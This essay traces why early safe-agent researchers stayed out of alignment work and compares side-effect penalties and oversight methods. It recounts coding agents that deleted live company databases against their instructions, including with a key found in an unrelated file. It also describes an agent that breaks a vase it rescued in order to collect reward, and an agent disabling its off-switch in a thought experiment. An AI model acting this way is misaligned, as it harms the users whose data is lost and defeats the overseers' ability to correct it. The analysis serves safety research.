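By this rough count, there was about an even chance that none of the safe-agent authors would be in this group. Their absence looks odd only if we expect people who had written about harmful agents to worry more than their colleagues about losing control of stronger ones. That expectation is natural, but it may be wrong.

### Stuart Russell as a comparison

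Russell is the most useful comparison because he was a senior academic with much the same training as the panelists, and he had not joined the Singularity Institute's circle. Yet he became one of the main people to bring established AI research into alignment.

Russell's interest went back to at least 1994, when the first edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?", according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He wrote it because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the question much, probably because success looked too far away. Weld and Etzioni published their paper on Asimov's First Law in the same year.

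Russell then spent nearly two decades making AI more capable. TIME's *Stuart Russell* describes how he became preoccupied with his old question much later, and how an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013 led him to campaign against autonomous weapons. De Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?* says that Russell was on the Paris Metro, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when he thought that the purpose of AI must be to improve the quality of human experience, but that AI doesn't know what that quality is. He put the idea aside for a while. Later he concluded that his field had made a basic mistake by calling machines intelligent when their actions achieve the machines' objectives, and he wanted machines that achieve human objectives instead.

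In January 2015 Russell drafted the open letter on beneficial AI and was the first to sign it. By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for grants from money Elon Musk had contributed.

People tend to remember a change of mind as more sudden than it was, so the textbook is better evidence than the train journey. It shows that Russell asked the right question for almost 20 years without doing much about it. By 2015 he also had colleagues, money and a method to offer, the inverse reinforcement learning that he and Andrew Ng had published in 2000. He mostly brought his own earlier ideas into alignment research. If other researchers behave the same way, the ideas in the papers on Asimov's laws would have entered the field only if someone who wrote those papers had joined it.

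### Did they think the danger too remote?

If doubts about loss of control kept these researchers out of alignment research, the most sceptical should have done the least of it, and any who came to believe in the danger should have started working on it. Etzioni fits the first prediction. He has publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence for years and still describes AI agents as tools.

Many experts share his view. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety, so their lack of concern may explain their unfamiliarity. Etzioni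 was almost certainly familiar with the idea that an obedient agent may do harm, since he co-wrote the 1994 paper about it.

Other researchers thought that human-level AI was very far off. In a January 2014 conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, Luke Muehlhauser described meeting some of them. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of the conversation. A researcher would tell him that AI was 300 years away, which would turn out to be an intuitive guess. When Muehlhauser asked whether they had considered progress per hour of skilled research instead of per calendar year, they would say they had never thought about it.

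Steinhardt was more sympathetic to these researchers. He said that even the best long-range forecasters had done badly, and that a scientist can work on the next hard problem whether AI is 20 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser replied that the date matters a great deal when someone is deciding which subfield to enter. Steinhardt agreed that it should somewhat influence the choice of field, but not the choice of problems within it. On either view, someone who expects AI in 300 years has no reason to leave a productive line of research for alignment.

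The evidence fits the second half of the prediction much less well. Slate Star Codex describes a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 responses. They asked about Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might end up with goals contrary to ours. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

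McAllester, the chair of the panel's control group, is an extreme example. He thought self-improving machines were dangerous and was trying to build one.

There is also little evidence of what the other three safe-agent authors, Spears, Tambe and Grosz, thought. Spears was not complacent about autonomous systems, but none of the three seems to have left a forecast about superintelligence. We can only guess from the panel's collective summary that they shared the general scepticism.

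*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) offers a reason why these researchers' expertise might not have made them more worried than their colleagues. It argues that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about things other than technology: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will continue on its past course. Knowing how to stop a softbot from deleting files doesn't settle any of these questions, so two people with the same technical training, such as Russell and Etzioni, can come to opposite conclusions about superintelligence.

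### The company of futurists

Perhaps some panelists were more interested than they let on, and stayed away because the subject had a bad reputation. The idea of boundary work, from the sociology of science, may help explain this. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses the term for the ways scientists publicly set their work apart from non-science. It argues that boundary work helps scientists gain authority and jobs, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research.

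One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who was competing with the Church for the authority to explain nature. The government would ask for national prayers against cattle plague or cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen gave the prayers some of the credit. Tyndall supported an experiment that would compare one hospital's death rates before and after the country prayed for it. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious argument.

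Horvitz drew a similar line in 2009 when he told The New York Times that "Technologists are replacing religion". The panel's interim report did the same by dividing outsiders into utopians and people frightened by films. Reassuring the public also served the last purpose Gieryn mentions, protecting research from political interference, since a frightened public might have asked politicians to restrict AI research.

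Others had made the religious comparison before Horvitz. Fisher and Severini cite several critics who accuse Ray Kurzweil of religious argument, and mention that when he was asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Some people who took superintelligence seriously began to avoid the movement's language because it sounded mystical. In 1983 Vernor Vinge had written that the technical process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important", a claim that would have given computer scientists nothing to work on.

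Boundary work is a good description of how the panel's leaders talked in public, but it doesn't establish whether they were sincere or had put the boundary in the right place. To show that reputation kept any of the four safe-agent authors out of alignment research, we would need evidence that one of them wanted to work on it and held back, and there is no sign of that.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Spears named a science-fiction writer in the title of *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, and the Naval Research Laboratory gave the paper a publication award in 2001. She later agreed to MIRI's interview. Mentioning Asimov may have been safer than mentioning the singularity, though, because AI researchers had been mentioning him for decades. Steinhardt suggested to Muehlhauser that researchers may not want to think their work could have bad social consequences. That reluctance would apply to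 people in any part of AI and has little to do with futurists.

Russell's case does not settle this either. He had written the standard textbook and could say odd things at little risk, but Etzioni, Grosz and Tambe were eminent too and could probably have done the same.

### A panel without a sequel

The panel published no final report, offered no research grants that we know of, and left no group to continue its work. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, give some reasons to think this matters. They study organised attempts to change what a field thinks or works on, and compare them to social movements.

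MIRI interviewed Scott Frickel, who helped develop the theory, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). In it, Muehlhauser lists the theory's four main propositions. A movement is more likely to start when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, and if its members have places to spend time with possible recruits. It must also present its ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ones that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances.

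The panel had plenty of high-status people, but most were not unhappy with the direction of AI. The panelists met in person for a single weekend and then advised their colleagues to concentrate on shorter-term problems. By the standards of Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement would have been a surprising result. But the theory is only a rough guide, since they offered its propositions as a starting point and Frickel warned that case studies can't establish general rules.

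Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford had much of what the panel lacked, and Grosz was the first to chair its committee, but it still did not bring the safe-agent work into alignment research. So a final report and a permanent group would probably not have been enough in 2009 either.

Grants for research on the problem itself might have made more difference. The 300 applications in early 2015 came within about three months of the open letter. Some applicants were surely just looking for money, but the number of applications suggests that many research groups were willing to work on beneficial AI once someone offered to fund it.

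### Customers in aviation, defence and security

Tambe and Spears already had people who wanted their research, which may be why they didn't move into alignment. Consistent with this explanation, both chose their direction before the panel met and independently of what it concluded.

Spears had worked for NASA's Goddard centre, the US standards institute and the Naval Research Laboratory before she became a professor. Her interview with Muehlhauser cites a 2004 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on verifying and testing learning systems, and a 2006 DARPA-sponsored meeting on "Trustable Deployed Adaptive Systems". Her DARPA work on aircraft and Tambe's work on airport patrols had also begun before the panel, so nothing said at Asilomar in 2009 can have caused these choices.

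Practical sponsors also offer problems on which progress can be measured. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that people tend to work on what they can evaluate, and that a good measure of progress would attract researchers to the problem of turning vague wishes into formal requirements. An engineer can measure whether a damaged aircraft remains stable, but in 2009 there was no agreed way to measure progress towards a friendly superintelligence. A young researcher who worked on it could not easily show a hiring committee that they had achieved anything.

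Being busy only partly explains this, because a busy researcher can still give a talk, cite a paper or send a student. The sponsors were not necessarily an obstacle either. DARPA was already interested in safe adaptation, and Steinhardt thought its concern about technology risks was good news for MIRI. DARPA might have paid for a joint project if anyone had proposed one.

This explanation also fits some of the four much better than others. Grosz had always worked mainly on collaboration, and the 2006 paper on Asimov's laws applied that interest to an unusual question. She therefore had less work to carry into alignment research than Spears did. The explanation does not fit Etzioni at all. No customer seems to have drawn him away from safe softbots, and he had long since moved on to other subjects when the panel began, 14 years after the 1994 paper.

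### Plans, proofs and learned systems

The safe-agent papers assumed that an agent has an explicit plan or a known model of its actions, but AI was moving towards systems that learn from data and have neither in readable form. If this mismatch kept the authors out of alignment research, they should have found it easiest to join while alignment researchers also worked with logic, and harder later.

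Alignment researchers worked with logic for most of the five years after the panel. MIRI studied Löb's theorem, and in January 2014 Muehlhauser imagined an AI system that used whatever methods worked for vision and movement but had a small, formally verified decision-making core, much as the verified seL4 kernel runs beneath unverified drivers.

A year later Russell told Quanta Magazine that AI should be "provably aligned" with human values. He gave the example of air traffic control, where engineers can describe very cautiously how aircraft can move and then prove that no two will collide. The proof holds in practice as long as the aircraft stay within that description. He also cited Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. So if an AI system could rewrite itself into any program, nobody could prove in advance that all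 the results would be safe. Russell thought the useful question was how far a system's experience could change the next version of itself.

Gordon had studied a small version of this question in 2000, when she worked out which changes to a plan preserve a property. She would have had a lot to discuss with Russell and MIRI, so the mismatch of methods can't explain why so little happened before about 2015.

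In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of Anthropic. In MIRI's (2014) edited transcript, Amodei pointed out that nobody could understand from the inside exactly what perceptual systems were doing. According to the list of disagreements MIRI (2014) released with the transcript, Steinhardt thought logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Both were right about where the field was going, and Spears had developed similar doubts about formal methods.

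The move to learned systems changed the methods more than the problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt and others. The first of the 2016 paper's five problems is negative side effects, such as those the pothole-filling robot causes along the highway.

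### How early alignment researchers dealt with academics

The remaining possibility is that the people who worried about superintelligence made it hard for others to join them. If so, we would expect them to have seldom approached researchers like the panelists and to have missed relevant academic work.

The October 2013 transcript contains an example of the second. Steinhardt described a method in which an expert drives a car and a learning program tries to infer the driver's goals. Yudkowsky answered, "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm." The method was inverse reinforcement learning, on which Russell and Ng had published a paper 13 years earlier. If Yudkowsky could miss a paper so close to his interests by two prominent researchers, he could easily have missed Tambe's work on office agents.

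Steinhardt also thought MIRI presented the problem badly. In the January 2014 conversation, he said he would start with poorly engineered systems and the growing number of autonomous ones, and then ask how to avoid unacceptable errors. He had visited MIRI's website and quickly come across claims he disagreed with, such as the orthogonality thesis (the idea that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal). He considered AI safety very important without accepting all of these claims, and didn't see why other researchers should have to accept them.

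Muehlhauser had already written a draft along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", a title that resembles those of Gordon's papers. Some people were unenthusiastic because they feared the draft would lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all". Muehlhauser accepted that it would appeal to most researchers more than talk of self-improving superintelligence, but he doubted that it would get them to do the work Yudkowsky considered useful.

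MIRI had some reason for this worry. Muehlhauser had noticed at its workshops that mathematicians could spend all day on a puzzle very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing it could use. The people who made progress were those who kept asking how an AI system would use the result. Still, fewer people will join a field if they must share its view of the problem before they begin.

Karnofsky told Yudkowsky in 2013 that friendly AI was too hard for a small team and had to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky couldn't see how everybody could know how to build a friendly AI without somebody having built an unfriendly one five years earlier. Muehlhauser had a related concern about secrecy, because knowledge of how to build a safe AI might also help people build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky also said that the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had tried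 to engage academics and failed.

They also disagreed about how much help academics would need. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a description in plain English was enough, since academics are trained to make problems precise. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone. He complained that people who invented theories of friendly AI did not try to break them the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky replied that fields often have this skill even when individuals lack it, because researchers are happy to criticise one another.

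MIRI did engage with universities. When Karnofsky asked whether engaging academia was worthwhile, Muehlhauser was confused by the suggestion that they disagreed, since he spent much of his working day doing it. Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT, and Muehlhauser's interview with Spears followed in 2014. But MIRI was looking mostly for mathematicians, and Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with people who worked on AI.

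Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, identify four mechanisms behind the AI safety community's growth: online community-building (through career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Most of these seem better suited to attracting students than professors who already run a laboratory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study and emphasises the community's close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which may leave too many people thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths. All three describe a much larger community than existed in 2009, so they are better evidence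 for how the separation lasted than for how it began.

The community's account of its own past may have helped this disconnect last. *Mind the Gap!* begins the history of AI safety with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and a student who learns this version has no reason to look for a planning paper from 1994.

The people who worried about extinction eventually found expert support elsewhere. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed new forms of international governance and said that the warnings of "these scientists and experts" had to be taken seriously. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres treated the statement as the settled view of experts who were deeply divided. The panel's co-chairs had done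 much the same in 2009, but with a reassuring message, when they told the public about the "overall comfort" of a group that included McAllester.

### What changed in 2015, and for whom

Several possible obstacles shrank considerably at about the same time. Musk's money was available from early 2015. Leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft had signed the open letter, so interest in the subject no longer looked eccentric. The letter's stated aim was hard for an engineer to object to: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." A year later, *Concrete Problems* described the research in the ordinary language of machine learning.

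Horvitz, Dietterich and Selman all gave the long-term question more attention around this time. Selman attributed the change in opinion mainly to progress in machine perception, which supports the view that researchers had stayed away because the danger seemed remote. But funding, the involvement of respected people and better framing all came within a couple of years of that progress, and any of them might have made it easier for the three to speak up. We can't separate these explanations in Russell's case either, so we can't tell from these four people which change mattered most.

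Etzioni, Grosz, Spears and Tambe, who had written about safe agents, are more informative because they did not move into alignment research. They could read the same letter and see the same progress as everybody else. If a lack of grants, fear for their reputations or MIRI's talk of superintelligence had been the main obstacle, at least one of them would probably have made alignment a main subject after 2015. None did, so the panel's failure to organise a movement explains less about these four than about the panel as a whole.

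An earlier invitation might have worked better, but there is no way to find out because nobody made the offer in 2009. Professors gain more students, grants and collaborators each year who depend on their current line of research, so an offer that could have been attractive in 2009 might have come too late in 2015.

Anyone at the Singularity Institute could also have taken up the authors' methods, and neither Etzioni's doubts nor Tambe's sponsors prevented that. The best available explanation for why this didn't happen is the way early alignment researchers worked. They knew of Weld and Etzioni's paper and had read some of Spears's work, but they had decided to look for people who would start from superintelligence and to leave verification to others.

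## Would the older methods have helped?

If someone had brought the safe-agent papers to the Singularity Institute in 2009, alignment researchers would probably have saved some time on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing a harmless goal. The papers would have helped less with neural networks, because the older methods needed a plan that people could read. The papers' most practical lesson concerns a kind of AI agent that none of the panelists had in 2009, one that runs commands on companies' live computer systems and occasionally deletes a database.

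### From constraints to penalties

Weld and Etzioni's planner protected only the conditions someone had written down. When alignment researchers took up side effects after 2016, they wanted agents that would leave things alone without such a list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files, which is close to the 1994 softbot. They thought constraints worked well when designers knew exactly what the agent must avoid, but were too rigid as a general answer, since a robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette.

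Weld and Etzioni had run into the same difficulty with the same dish. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," they wrote, and asked how many. Their min-consume constraint was meant to answer this, but they had no efficient way to satisfy it. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s differs from s′, and β sets how much the difference matters. The robot gets a penalty for breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs it.

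Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state s in the set S of all states. R(x; s) expresses how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version it is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states, and gaining access to one state doesn't make up for losing another.

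Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces access to states with the ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could earn on the i-th of these if it took action a now and then did its best. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they defined

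Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and gave the agent a reward of

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ has the same role as β.

### One paper on one disk

A disk with an attached tape drive holds a single paper. The paper can be on the disk, on tape, on both or nowhere, which makes four states. The agent can copy the paper to tape, delete it from the disk, restore it from tape, erase the tape or do nothing. The paper starts on the disk only, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for getting it off the disk.

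Under dont-disturb(on disk ∨ on tape), the agent may delete the paper only after copying it, because otherwise the condition would become false. A restore constraint with the same condition leads to the same plan. The planner starts with the deletion, finds that the paper would be missing at the end, and adds the copy.

For relative reachability, the agent can reach all four states from the start. Once no copy of the paper exists, it can't reach any other state, so deleting the paper without copying it first loses three of the four states, and d = 3/4. If the agent copies the paper first, it can still reach all four states after the deletion, so d = 0.

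For attainable utility, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the paper is on the disk, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that does nothing can earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that deletes the paper earns 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, so the penalty is 9, or 0.9 after dividing by 10. If a copy is on tape, the agent can restore the paper and miss only one step, worth 0.9, so the penalty is 0.09 after the same division.

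All four methods therefore favour copying. They give different answers if the tape drive breaks and the agent must either delete the only copy or fail at its task.

| Method | Compares the world with | Delete at once | Copy, then delete | Tape drive broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | The moment of the order, after every action | Forbidden | Allowed | Refuses the order |
| restore | The moment of the order, at the end only | Breaks the constraint | Satisfies it | Deletes the paper |
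| Relative reachability | What would have happened without the last action | 3/4 | 0 | Deletes the paper if β < 4 |
| Attainable utility | What would have happened without the last action | 0.9 | 0.09 | Deletes the paper if λ < 1.11 |

With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent would destroy the only copy. Under relative reachability, the penalty for deletion falls from 3/4 to 1/4 when the drive is broken, because the agent had fewer states left to lose. But the paper's author loses just as much in both cases. Both penalties measure the agent's options as a substitute for what people value.

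The advantage of the later methods is that nobody has to mention papers. The auxiliary reward in this example was about the paper, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, using 30 by default. In the disk example, a random reward function will rank some state other than "nowhere" highest three times out of four, and deleting the paper makes that state unreachable. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random functions were enough to prevent side effects in one of their tests, a simulated room where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner. Weld and Etzioni had nothing comparable, and it's hard to see how they could have got it from a planner that only checked listed conditions.

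### Change compared with what?

Nothing moves on the disk unless the agent moves it. Krakovna and colleagues showed why this matters by putting an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish travels along the belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to cross the room, and it can do so just as quickly with or without touching the sushi. When the agent was penalised for changes from the starting state, using either relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible, and it did worse than an agent with no penalty.

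The formula for dont-disturb has the same flaw. It compares each later state with the first one, regardless of who caused the difference, even though Weld and Etzioni did not want agents to clean up after other people. It gives sensible results only under their assumption that nobody except the agent changes anything. If a dont-disturb constraint protected the sushi, the constraint would fail when the customer ate it, and an agent determined to satisfy the formula would have to intervene.

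Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change and the agent keeps receiving a penalty for it. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break. Turner and colleagues instead compared each action only with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized for the rescue once.

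The 1994 paper contains a different remedy. A restore constraint doesn't apply where it contradicts the user's goal, so an agent whose goal is to have the vase off the belt doesn't have to put it back on. The planner can detect this conflict because the goal is a logical sentence that it can compare with the constraint. A reward function contains no such sentence. If alignment researchers had known about this exception, they might have recognised the vase problem sooner, but they would still have needed a new solution for agents that learn from rewards.

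Step-by-step comparison has its own weakness, because it can miss delayed harm. Suppose someone will switch an agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so Turner and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling it now. Comparing with being switched off would give a penalty of 250, using the discount in their experiments. The version of their agent that learned without a model of the world failed this test. They suggested simulating several steps, which, like the 1994 planner, requires a good model of the world.

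Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. An agent that drives would not be penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too. Weld and Etzioni also relied on inaction when they argued that their constraints could never conflict.

Exact relative reachability requires the agent to work out how to get from every state to every other, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical beyond small grid worlds. So although researchers by 2019 understood side effects much better than Weld and Etzioni had, they still had no method they could install on an office computer.

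### Learning without a new check

Some of Gordon's learning operators, such as deleting an arrow from a plan P, need no new check because they never add to L(P), the set of action sequences that the plan permits. Engineers who train a neural network further would like a similar guarantee, but the network has no explicit arrows that they could delete.

For example, a tiny network might decide whether to delete an item by adding up the weights that apply: one if the user has asked for a clean-up, one if the item is a temporary file, and one if it is a database. It deletes the item if the total is above zero. The weights start at 0, −1 and −1, so the network deletes nothing. An engineer then trains it to delete temporary files on request. Training raises the request and temporary-file weights, say by 2 each, so the three weights become 2, 1 and −1. When the user asks for a clean-up, a temporary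 file now scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the network deletes it, as the engineer wanted. A database scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the network deletes it too, although the training data included no databases.

Ordinary training shifts nearly all of a large network's billions of weights, so incremental reverification, which relies on small changes, doesn't work either. Researchers on Soar, a long-running attempt to build a general problem-solver, had warned Gordon that even a simple and elegant learning mechanism could make their system much less predictable.

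One part of Gordon's method does carry over. Her plans specify which actions an agent may take in each state, but not how it chooses among them, and she pointed out that the basis for the choice didn't matter to the properties she proved. A neural network could therefore make the choice. Designers would verify the set of permitted actions once, and a separate program would block all others. Further training could then change the agent's preferences without changing the permitted actions, so L(P) would stay the same and nobody would have to repeat the proof.

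This works only if the designers verify everything the plan permits, including actions the network has never taken. If they only test the network, see that it sometimes deletes files, and block the delete command, the network will take its second choice instead, which might be to overwrite the file with an empty one. In Gordon's framework, the earlier proof would have covered that second choice, but tests of the network's usual behaviour would not have.

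The approach suits agents with a limited set of actions, such as planetary rovers or the self-modifying antivirus programs that Gordon wanted to keep from turning into viruses. It does little to control what a language model writes, because a dangerous answer can be worded in too many ways to list and forbid.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the incident, mostly from the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it had trouble with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some cloud storage, and used a digital key it found in an unrelated file to send the command to Railway,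 the company's cloud provider. But the storage belonged to the live system. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the backups too. Some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Railway later restored the data.

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. That is roughly a dont-disturb constraint in English, though Weld and Etzioni would not have allowed the exception for direct orders.

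Their planner would have needed a constraint such as

dont-disturb(exists(v) ∨ backup(v))

for every storage volume v in the live system. Writing this down is easy, since any company would put its customer database on a list of things to protect. The planner would also have needed a correct description of the delete command, and that was harder to come by. In Railway's dashboard, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Through the programming interface that the agent used, there was no delay. Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April, includes a staff member's explanation of this difference. The documentation for the interface did state that the deletion was permanent, but someone who knew only the dashboard could easily have described the command as reversible.

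*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident by Abdelwahab, explains that the command also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. If the description had left this out, the planner would have concluded that a backup would remain and would have allowed the deletion. With a complete description, it could not have relied on those backups and would have had to make a separate copy first or refuse.

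Even a perfect description of the command would not have been enough if the planner had misidentified the volumes. Abdelwahab thinks that agents often fail to distinguish live systems from test systems. Dont-disturb protects only what follows from the agent's initial description of the world, so a live volume that was not labeled as live would have had no protection. A company could protect every volume as a precaution. Its agents would then have to back up even test data before deleting it, which seems a minor inconvenience.

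A larger obstacle is that Weld and Etzioni's planner can only use actions whose effects someone has listed in full. The agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose program that can send almost any message to almost any server. The effects of a curl command depend on the text of the message and on software that runs elsewhere. The planner couldn't have sent this request unless someone had first described the request's effects. It also couldn't have done most of the work that companies use coding agents for.

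The 1994 method would have made the biggest difference by applying the rule inside the planner, so that an action that fails the check never gets into the plan. Cursor's rule was text that the model took into account along with everything else, and it failed to stop the command. Afterwards the model wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science cautions that a model can produce such a confession without understanding what it did, so the confession is poor evidence of the cause.

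An earlier case shows this more plainly. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Better definitions would not have helped, because a freeze forbids every change to the live system, whether or not it is harmful. The engineer, Jason Lemkin, needed a mechanism to enforce the freeze on the agent.

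### Limits outside the agent

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway mostly changed its own systems. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. The key the agent found gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered keys limited to a single project, and it planned to make that option more obvious. Railway's own agent must show destructive changes to a user for review before they take effect.

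Weld and Etzioni had noticed that this kind of change makes an agent's job easier. They called an environment "stabilized" if people had arranged it so that messes are easy to undo, for example by adding a dishwasher to a kitchen or making computer commands reversible. They also mentioned confirmation prompts before deleting all your files, as a primitive way for a computer to keep people from harming themselves. According to Crane, Railway's interface had not required confirmation.

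Abdelwahab gives no test results for these protections and overstates one of them, claiming that an AI agent can't go rogue if it connects to Railway through a fixed set of tools. The agent can't run commands outside that set, but it can still do harm with the commands in it. Review also loses much of its benefit if the user approves changes without reading them.

Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a limit of this kind in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They started from attainable utility preservation, which they thought had three weaknesses: it requires computing the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to set λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks that score each proposed action. Their method penalizes the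 agent for actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else.

They then adjust λ after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓ measures the harm done, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If ℓ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and α is 0.05, then a harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so in the long run one action in 20 does harm, which is the rate the user chose. Overman and Bayati proved that the harm rate will not settle above the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution would eventually prevent harm.

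On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, weaker overseers used the method to keep a strong agent within the limit, even though the agent was deliberately working against its users. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that record unethical behaviour, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent kept earning rewards. In both tests the rate of violations closely matched the target.

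This is much better evidence than anyone had for the safe-agent methods on such tasks, but the guarantee is only about averages. One harmful action in 20 may be tolerable when the harm is untidy code that a colleague can correct, but not when it is a deleted database. Although lowering α makes the agent more careful after each mistake, the method still responds to mistakes that have already happened. It also depends on somebody noticing them, because undetected damage counts as ℓ = 0 and the formula then relaxes the limit slightly.

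An absolute rule that a separate program enforces works better for a few specific disasters, while penalties suit the many smaller harms that nobody can list in advance. A company could use both, much as Weld and Etzioni ranked `dont-disturb` above the user's orders and `restore` below them.

### Proofs at scale

The usual objection to formal verification, which Spears came to share, was that it doesn't scale to complex systems. That objection is now much weaker for ordinary software, as the proofs for 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) show. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude work on the libraries' compiled code, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

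The two companies built on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 starting points in the libraries, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Tests could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs took a few weeks.

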